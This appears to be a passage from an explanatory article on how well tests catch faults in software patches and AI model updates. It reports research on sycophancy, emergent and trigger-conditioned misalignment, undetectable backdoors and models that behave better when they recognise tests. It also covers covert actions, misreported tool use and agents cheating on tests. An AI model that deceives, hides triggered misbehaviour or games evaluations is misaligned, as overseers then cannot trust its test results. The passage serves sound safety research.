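DeepDiff tries to catch such patches by comparing the repaired program with the vulnerable one. The two should behave the same way on any input that doesn't crash the vulnerable program, so nobody has to write an expected result for each input. With inputs that an AI model had designed to expose differences, the comparison caught 64% of the 251 wrong patches, while checking the same inputs only for crashes or failed builds caught 6%. With inputs made by altering the original exploit, the comparison caught only 10%.

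The comparison also raised false alarms for 18% of 134 correct patches, many of them because developers had deliberately changed some harmless behaviour. Another OpenSC fix, for example, makes the program stop with an error where the old version carried on without crashing. Like other regression tests, DeepDiff relies on the old program behaving correctly in everything that isn't supposed to change, so a person still has to look at each difference. DeepDiff also wouldn't have exposed the gap in plexus-utils, because both the old and repaired versions accepted the file in `target_EVIL` without crashing.

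## Does an updated model that passed its tests behave as intended in use?

Someone who doubts a security fix can read it to see what it does, but nobody can tell how an updated AI model will behave by reading its weights, the billions of numbers that make up most of the model. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives better answers, and an update can change all of them at once. AI developers therefore depend on tests even more than programmers do, and good tests are harder to write.

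Suppose the shop's support agent runs on a model that has just been updated. One sentence can state the right result for any invoice request, but no rule gives the right reply to every possible customer email. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave, but it is written in ordinary prose, and two people can disagree about whether a reply follows it.

Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If a model answers a question harmfully one time in 100, a test that asks that question once will pass 99% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measures failure rates by asking the same questions repeatedly, and reports that one model can be expected to fail about ten times as often in use as another with a similar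 benchmark score.

Regression tests also give less assurance for a model than for ordinary code, because training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on any other. Editing the invoice function, by contrast, leaves the voucher code unchanged.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

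According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally looked good before release on the company's fixed sets of test questions, including those about behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

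The A/B test was a poor substitute because people often like being agreed with. It also wasn't independent of the training. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as one of the reward signals in training, and the A/B test counted the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-up would do well on it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

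OpenAI believes the new signal helped weaken the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks they may have caused the problem in combination.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI trusted favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

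OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. Blocking releases on impressions can delay good updates, but it's hard to judge how many, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

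### Emergent misalignment

A sycophancy test should catch the next sycophantic update, but it won't catch a problem that nobody has thought of. Betley and colleagues found such a problem in 2025, when they gave GPT-4o extra training (*fine-tuning*) on 6,000 Python coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

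A developer who fine-tunes a model on code will naturally test the code it writes. Those tests might reveal the security flaws but not the praise for Nazis. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result.

The effect isn't limited to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are harder to remove from training data. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, found that training a model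 to stop refusing requests in a narrow area can also cause broader misalignment.

But narrow training doesn't always cause broad misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the original result with GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed the effect consistently across repeated training runs. When Wang and colleagues trained models on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model was already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. When they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Developers therefore can't assume that narrow training will have only narrow effects, or predict what the other effects will be.

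### Misbehaviour that appears only with a cue

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove emergent misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can appear fixed in standard tests and still misbehave when a question resembles the harmful training data. They call this *conditional misalignment*, and note that the original 2025 paper on emergent misalignment already included one case.

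In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model can learn to misbehave mainly when a particular instruction is present, without harmless training examples for contrast. Saxena fine-tuned three open models only on harmful medical advice, always with an instruction to put the answer between two tags. The models then gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with that instruction, but at most 1.0% of the time without it.

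The table shows the share of misaligned answers in several of these experiments.

| Model and training data | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Instruction to format the answer as Python text | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | The same | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | The same | Near zero | 0.41% |
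| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Statement that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, harmful medical advice only | Instruction to put the answer between tags | 0.0% | 22.8% |

None of these cues would make a user suspicious, because programmers often ask for answers in a particular format. In Saxena's tests without the cue, none of the Qwen model's 400 answers were misaligned. By the rule of three, its misalignment rate was below about 0.75%, but this bound applies only to questions without the tags.

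Ordinary training after the harmful training worked much better than mixing the two, leaving a rate of only 0.41% even with the cue. Mixing can even create a hidden trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that this can happen when trainers add clean examples to similar harmful ones that have almost no effect by themselves, and that, up to a point, more clean examples make the trigger stronger.

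Some cues are hard to guess even for someone who knows how the model was trained. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography and included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", hoping the model would behave this way only when told to. The resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler without an instruction, and nearly always did with the training instruction. But some also often did so when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

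These experiments show that passing tests made of standard questions is weak evidence of how a model will answer questions that look different. The rates don't measure how many real updates have such hidden problems, because in every experiment the researchers added the harmful examples on purpose and used models that are now old. Developers can search their training data for harmful examples and write test questions that resemble them, whereas outside testers who see only the finished model have to guess which questions to ask.

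### Planted triggers that no amount of querying can find

A dishonest trainer can hide behavior in a model that testers have no hope of finding by guessing inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a *backdoor*, a hidden way to control the model's decisions. It can then secretly sell applicants advice on changing the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

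Their theorem is about classifiers, models that sort inputs into groups, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. It assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can calculate easily but can't feasibly reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do, then for every method of training a classifier, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor with these properties:

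- With a secret key, the trainer can slightly alter any input so that the classifier changes its answer.
- Without the key, no efficient algorithm that can only submit inputs and see the outputs can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one.
- Seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key to make new ones.

An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An algorithm could find the backdoor given unlimited time, which the bank doesn't have.

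This kind of backdoor is worse than the administrator's session number, which anyone could find by reading the code. Someone who inspects the classifier might notice a suspicious mechanism but still couldn't feasibly find an input that triggers it. Under different assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for two simple kinds of neural network, even someone with all the weights and the training data can't feasibly tell that there is a backdoor.

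The theorem doesn't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a real model, and it doesn't cover every way of planting one. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. A defender who has the model's weights, and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can then work out the rule that sets off the backdoor. If the attacker's examples were enough to teach the model the rule, the defender can run the same training on a similar set and get a model that has also learned it. But this doesn't help a tester who has never seen the backdoor work, because that tester has no examples of the trigger.

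### Behaviour too rare for a thousand tests

Even without a hidden trigger, a model might do something harmful in one conversation in a million. A thousand random test conversations have about a 0.1% chance of including a harmful one. But if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had one conversation a week, the model would do this about 500 times a week. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also says that behaviour developers of current models have almost no chance of seeing in tests can be common in public use.

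By the rule of three, ruling out such a rate would take about three million clean conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast rare behaviour from far fewer. A prompt that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one if repeated often enough. They therefore estimated the probability that each prompt would cause the behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*, instead of recording whether it did. They could sometimes calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Otherwise, they sampled many answers to the same prompt.

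Most of the risk usually comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities. The researchers forecast how high these will be in a larger set. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that for large n the scores follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger values of n.

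For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^-4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in n. One prompt in 10,000 should then exceed about 10^-2.7, or 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 should exceed about 10^-1.8, or 1 in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see nothing wrong.

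Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the worst prompt, though, the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

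The forecasts also assume that people's prompts will resemble the test prompts, which isn't true of attackers who adapt to the model. The largest simulated deployment was about a thousand times the size of the test set, whereas real use can be millions of times larger. And the method works only for behaviour that someone has decided to measure, so it wouldn't have helped OpenAI foresee sycophancy unless OpenAI had been looking for it.

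Newer methods are meant to reduce the computation needed for the estimates. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically pause sampling and concentrate on the partial answers that seem most likely to lead to the rare behaviour.

### Replaying real conversations

Test prompts often differ from what users write because developers choose them to be difficult. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes testing a new model on recent ChatGPT conversations instead. The company removes identifying information and the old model's last reply, then has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checks for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about having used a tool. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations to see how well the test results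 predicted the model's behaviour.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared replaying conversations with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They studied 13 cases in which the real rate of some bad behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases, while the usual test did so in 7, barely better than chance. A test of difficult prompts can show that a model is capable of some bad behaviour but still be a poor guide to whether users will see more of it.

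OpenAI reports that its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour the company calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, the same problem that makes mocks misleading in software tests. When a behaviour's rate hardly changed between models, assuming it would stay the same often gave a better forecast.

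OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. Outside auditors don't have access to private conversations, and when OpenAI tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI found that the forecasts were worst where people's use of the models had changed most since the collection was made, especially for technical work and agents.

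### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Replaying real conversations also helps with a problem that ordinary programs don't have. A model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If it behaves better when it can tell, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use. The test is then a cue, like the fishing trip, but one that makes the model behave well.

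OpenAI measured evaluation awareness by asking models to label transcripts as tests or real use. It also searched the models' written reasoning for statements about being tested and, more broadly, for any reasoning about oversight. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labelled almost 100% of traditional evaluations, including SWE-bench, as tests.

These measures have different weaknesses. A model that can correctly identify a test when asked might still take one without considering whether it is being tested. Searching its reasoning avoids that problem but misses anything the model doesn't write down.

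It's also harder to measure how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. In an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised by the online reference site Longterm Wiki, researchers suppressed a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. The share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from zero to between 1% and 9%. This suggests the model had avoided some bad behaviour because it recognised the tests, although interfering with a model's internal activity might cause some misbehaviour by itself.

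The site also describes an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, so some of the improvement could come from the model recognising more tests. An increase of about two percentage points is too small to explain most of a fall of nearly 13 points, unless the model often recognised tests without showing signs of it.

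The usual worry is that a model with bad aims will behave well whenever it recognises a test, but people disagree about how much this matters. The essay *Deployment Awareness* argues that the danger is smaller if the model recognises most tests but not all. If it recognises 99% of 10,000 tests, it will mistake the other 100 for real use. If it misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is testing it, the testers will see it misbehave in those 100. To avoid being caught, it would have to behave well whenever it had any doubt about whether it was being tested, which might include much of its real use.

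This argument works best for frequent misbehaviour. If the model would misbehave in only one real situation in 1,000, those 100 tests have about a 10% chance of catching it. The argument also depends on which tests the model fails to recognise. OpenAI's results suggest that developers can test everyday behaviour in ways that models can't distinguish from real use. But an opportunity to do serious harm, such as a chance to disable the company's monitoring, may never come up in the conversations that OpenAI replays. Testers have to invent such situations, and models recognise invented situations most easily.

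## What do stronger tests, review and gradual release add?

A team that doesn't want to rely only on passing tests can strengthen the tests, have someone read the change, or release it to a few users first. All three find faults that ordinary tests miss, but any of them could still miss the fault in the shop's invoice function.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing, which Yu and colleagues used on SWE-bench Verified, exposes tests that run code without checking the result. A tool makes many copies of the program (*mutants*), each with one small fault, and runs the test suite on all of them. If every test passes on a mutant, the suite does not adequately check the code containing that fault.

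Some mutants survive because the planted edit does not change what the program does. No test can catch these, and no tool can identify all of them, so engineers can waste time on them. Older tools also plant faults by fixed rules, such as swapping a plus for a minus, which produces many mutants that nobody cares about.

Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used a language model to get around both problems. They gave the model descriptions of past privacy faults, and it planted similar faults in Meta's current code and wrote tests that pass on the current code and fail on the faulty version. Engineers reviewed only the tests, so they didn't have to examine harmless mutants. The system produced 571 tests, and engineers accepted 73% of those they reviewed. 277 of the tests ran no new lines of code, so a team that judged tests by coverage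 would have discarded them.

But mutation testing can't reveal that the code is missing a check. If a tool reverses the `if` in the invoice function, or makes the function return nothing instead of the PDF, one of Ana's two tests fails. The suite would get a perfect score despite the missing check, because the tool can only change code that exists. And since Meta's tests have to pass on the current code, they can also preserve an existing fault.

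*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to find faults in a change before Meta accepts it. A model infers what the engineer intended from the change and its description, then lists ways the change could go wrong. It inserts those faults into the old version and writes tests to catch them. If one of these tests passes on the old version and fails on the new one, the change has altered some behaviour, perhaps by accident.

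Becker and colleagues asked 41 engineers whether such an alteration was intended. Eight immediately confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The other 33 did not confirm a bug, but dismissing a message took only a few minutes. The check would still have missed the invoice function, because it was a new feature with no old version on which a test could pass.

### A property test for splitting a bill

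Suppose the shop lets friends share the cost of a gift, and an agent writes this function to divide the price:

```python
def split(cents, people):
    return [cents // people] * people
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down. A developer tests splitting 900 cents among three people, expecting 300 each, and 1,000 cents among four, expecting 250 each. Both tests pass. But if three people split 100 cents, each pays 33 and the shop loses a cent.

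A *property-based test* states a rule that every result must obey and leaves a tool to generate the inputs. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, the developer could write:

```python
@given(st.integers(min_value=0),
       st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=20))
def test_split(cents, people):
    assert sum(split(cents, people)) == cents
```

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. Most amounts don't divide evenly, so it would almost certainly find a failure and then look for a simpler one, such as one cent split between two people. The developer only needs to think of the rule that the shares must add up to the price, not of uneven amounts.

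A function that charged the first person the full amount would also satisfy that rule. A second rule, that no two shares differ by more than a cent, catches this mistake. Both [34, 33, 33] and [33, 33, 34] satisfy the two rules. A test that compares the output with one fixed list would reject one of them, although the shop probably doesn't mind who pays the extra cent.

The method depends on someone thinking of the right rule. Testing the rule "nobody gets an invoice that belongs to someone else" would have exposed the fault in the invoice function at once. Hand-picked examples can also catch faults that the rules miss, and *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) recommends using both kinds of test.

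AI agents can now find many rules to test by reading a program's documentation. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had agents write property tests for ten widely used programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. The researchers filed 180 bug reports from the results. Others had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers have confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and haven't yet responded to the rest.

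### Fuzzing, differential testing and held-out tests

Fuzzing also generates inputs, often millions of them, but usually checks only whether the program crashes. Nobody has to write a rule, and crashes often point to the memory errors that attackers exploit. But fuzzing the invoice function all night could still miss an error that doesn't cause a crash.

Naziri and colleagues found that MetaMut, a specialised fuzzer, caused 23 crashes in two compilers over 12 hours. The agents' property tests caused four, all different from MetaMut's. Most of the bugs the property tests found were wrong results, which a check for crashes can't detect. The researchers therefore suggest using a fuzzer to generate the inputs and AI-written rules to judge the outputs.

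*Differential testing* uses a second program's output as the expected result. A tester gives both programs the same input and investigates any difference. For example, one of the agents' tests checked a function that averages numbers across groups of devices. The test calculated the same averages with another library and compared the results. Differential testing misses any mistake that both programs share.

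The second program can also be the original human fix. In the study of 877 AI patches, PatchDiff compared patches with the human fixes and flagged 215 that had passed the projects' full test suites. But as Wu and colleagues point out, a team repairing a live bug has no finished fix to compare with, so it has to use the old version, as DeepDiff does.

Held-out tests help catch code that an agent has fitted to the tests it can see. Once the team sends a failure back to the agent for repair, that test is no longer held out, and the team needs a new one for the final check. Hiding tests doesn't help when the tester and the agent misread the requirements in the same way.

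### The price of stricter tests

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes, half of them correct, and the tests accept all 500 correct ones and 100 wrong ones. A stricter suite rejects 50 of those wrong changes but also 100 correct ones, because some of its tests require details nobody asked for. The share of accepted changes that are correct rises from 83% to 89%. But the team loses 100 good changes to stop 50 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a bad change does more than twice as much harm as losing a good one.

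Filters meant to remove wrong patches can also discard correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe a comparison across ten repair tools that counted how often a tool's first choice of patch was correct. The count was 176 without filtering. One filter lowered it to 127, while another raised it to 185. In a separate experiment with AI-written tests, about 48% of the fixes that the tests accepted were correct, but the tests rejected four-fifths of all the correct fixes.

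Tests also take time. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues summarise, repair tools sometimes found fewer correct fixes with larger test suites, because running the tests left less time to try patches. Fast computers may make the running time negligible, but someone still has to investigate each false alarm.

### What readers see, and how often they miss it

A careful reader of the invoice function may notice that it never uses its `user` argument. They could also spot the administrator's session number, which random tests would almost never hit, or ask the shop's owner whether the average rating should include spam. Maintainers also object to designs that work today but will cause trouble later, which no test of current behaviour can detect.

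However, readers are bad at running a program in their heads. Few would look at the Sphinx patch and think of an empty tuple. They also usually see only the edited lines, so they can miss a conflict with code elsewhere.

The share of faults that code review catches depends on the fault, the reader and the size of the change. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers per patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches. For each of the other 71, at least one developer must have been wrong, unless the right answer was unclear.

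AI reviewers also do worse on larger programs. In ImpossibleBench, they missed many of the cheats in real projects. They were looking for one known kind of misconduct, which should be easier than looking for any fault.

Giving an AI reviewer written rules helps. After two global outages in late 2025, the internet company Cloudflare had AI reviewers check all its code against a set of engineering rules. One rule bans `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. This shortcut in the programming language Rust stops a program when something has gone wrong. A person has to look at any change that a reviewer flags as a possible violation. Cloudflare says the rules would have blocked the code behind both outages. That is plausible, but Cloudflare had already learned from the outages which rules it needed.

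### Twice the code and fewer readers

In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of changes each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

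| Measure | Before the target | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

Despite the thinner review, the share of changes that undo an earlier change (*reverts*) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that ordinary checks are often enough, because the company would probably have had to undo many more of these changes if a large share had broken something important.

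The result is consistent with the benchmarks, where a sizeable share of passing patches were wrong. Many of those patches fail only on unusual inputs, or differ from what a maintainer would like but do little harm. The company's developers could also correct an agent's work before submitting it, whereas the benchmark agents worked alone.

Other organisations have also cut back on code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. In the open-source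 projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most of the changes that people made with AI closed without any explicit review.

AI review does not appear to have eliminated the difficulty of handling so many changes. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid, which is extra work.

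### What a revert rate misses

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change rather than repair it. Programmers often fix the fault instead. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, while all changes had grown 1.8-fold. They couldn't tell whether the additional fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code.

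He et al. say that counting reverts and quick follow-up fixes misses defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. They interpret their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company's AI-authored changes may also have been safer to begin with, since nobody assigned changes to AI at random.

Revert rates are least informative about vulnerabilities. The gap in the plexus-utils fix lasted nine years, and the fix would have counted as a success throughout. The invoice function would also count as a success until somebody discovered what Ben could do. Even then, the shop would probably add the missing check and keep the feature, so the fault would never be recorded as a revert.

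### CrowdStrike and the missing first stage

In a gradual release, a company first gives a change to a small group of users or computers and watches for problems. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this *canarying*, after the canaries that miners used to detect gas. If the group has no more errors than everyone else, the company extends the release. Otherwise it *rolls back* the change by restoring the previous version.

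According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company was already releasing new versions of its security software in stages in July 2024, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. But it also sent out small files describing new attack techniques, and it did not release these in stages because it wanted to respond quickly to new threats.

The mismatch between 20 and 21 input fields had been in the software since February. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the automated tests used a fixed set of only 12 cases, and none exposed the mismatch. Four earlier files then worked without trouble in March and April, which gave the company too much confidence.

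CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many that had received it were crashing too quickly to download the replacement, and people had to repair them by hand. It took ten days for the number of computers online to return to about 99% of its usual level.

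If CrowdStrike had started with one in every thousand of those devices, about 8,500 would have crashed, and it could have stopped the release there. It has since started releasing these updates in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) and US agencies recommend controlled deployment in joint guidance published three months after the failure.

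The first users to receive a release can find faults that no tester imagined, because they supply their own inputs. If the company chooses these users at random, their activity is also a fair sample of real use, which test suites rarely are. The rule of three can then put an upper limit on the failure rate, as long as monitoring detects the failures. Cloudflare instead starts some releases with customers on its free plan, which limits the damage but could miss a fault in a feature that only paying customers use.

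### When stopping a release doesn't undo the damage

Gradual release works best when a failure is visible soon after the change and disappears when the company reverses it. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that gradual release can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That is a large share for one precaution, but most incidents would still occur.

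Some faults don't appear during a gradual release, such as the one that caused Google's June 2025 outage. Some changes also do lasting damage before anyone can stop them.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes such a failure. A new cleanup task was supposed to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The task requested the blocks awaiting deletion from another program but left a required value empty, so the program returned every block and the task began deleting them all. The change had passed its initial tests and code review, which focused on requests made by customers, not on a task running by itself.

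The task worked through the blocks gradually, so an engineer was able to stop it after 50 minutes, when it had taken about 1,100 of 4,306 offline. But Cloudflare then needed more than four hours to restore everything, because the task had also deleted the settings that connected some customers' addresses to Cloudflare's services. Cloudflare now plans to keep copies of this data that it can restore quickly, and to block deletions automatically when they happen too fast or affect too many customers.

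Data theft is worse, because restoring a backup doesn't take back what a thief has read. It also may not trigger an alarm. When Ben downloads Ana's invoice, the server records a successful request, just as it does when Ana downloads it. A release to 1% of customers might include nobody who tries another invoice number, and attackers have no reason to try during the week when the shop is watching most closely. If the change is a security fix, a slow release can help attackers, because customers who haven't received it remain exposed.

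Monitoring can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update did. The shop could set an alarm for any customer who downloads more than 50 invoices in an hour. That would catch Ben if he tried to download everyone's invoices, but not if he downloaded only Ana's.

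## Can proof replace testing?

Dijkstra's answer to the limits of testing was to prove programs correct. *Formal verification* does this with a computer's help. Someone writes a *formal specification*, which states the requirements in precise mathematical language, and a program checks a proof that the software meets them on every input the proof's assumptions allow.

A proof can cover every input at once. Suppose a corrected version of the shop's bill-splitting function divides the price in cents by the number of people, giving a quotient q and a remainder r, so the price is q × people + r. The function charges r people q + 1 cents each and everyone else q cents. The total is r(q + 1) + (people − r)q, which simplifies to q × people + r, the original price. This holds for every price and every group of at least one person, whereas a property-based test tries perhaps 100 combinations.

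### A proved sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose the shop wants to list a product's ratings from lowest to highest. An agent writes this function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Sort(ratings: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] <= result[j]
{
  result := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires that no number in the result be larger than a later one. The function ignores the ratings and returns an empty list, which meets the requirement because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is valid for every possible list of ratings even though the program is useless. One ordinary test, checking that [4, 2] becomes [2, 4], would have exposed the problem.

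The specification needs a second line:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(result) == multiset(ratings)
```

This requires the result to contain the same numbers, each as many times as before. If the rule were only that both lists contain the same values, a function could turn [5, 5, 1] into [1, 5] and still satisfy it.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it sorts correctly. The same is true of any question about what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

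No tool can always tell whether a program sorts correctly. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. Given any program P, we can build a new program that runs P, throws away its result and then sorts a list. The new program sorts correctly exactly when P stops. A tool that could always recognise a correct sorting program could therefore also tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

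The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct. A verifier can stop without an answer on programs it can't handle, or the programmer can supply the proof and have the computer check each step. Programmers can also write simpler code that is easier to prove correct.

### Specifications that miss the intent

Gaps like the one in the sorting example occur in serious verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a search of more than eight months for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which has to keep copies of the same data consistent across several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs, including two in specifications.

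Networks sometimes deliver a request twice. IronFleet had code to ignore the duplicate, but its specification didn't require it to. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and IronFleet still passed verification. A payment service built on the altered version could have charged a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because an application could remove duplicates itself.

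A presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind a language for writing both programs and proofs, describes a more recent example in which an AI model converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved it correct. The theorem is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. That is a sensible requirement, but a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also meet it, without saving any space. The converted library also passed a test suite, which is a way to check what the theorem leaves out.

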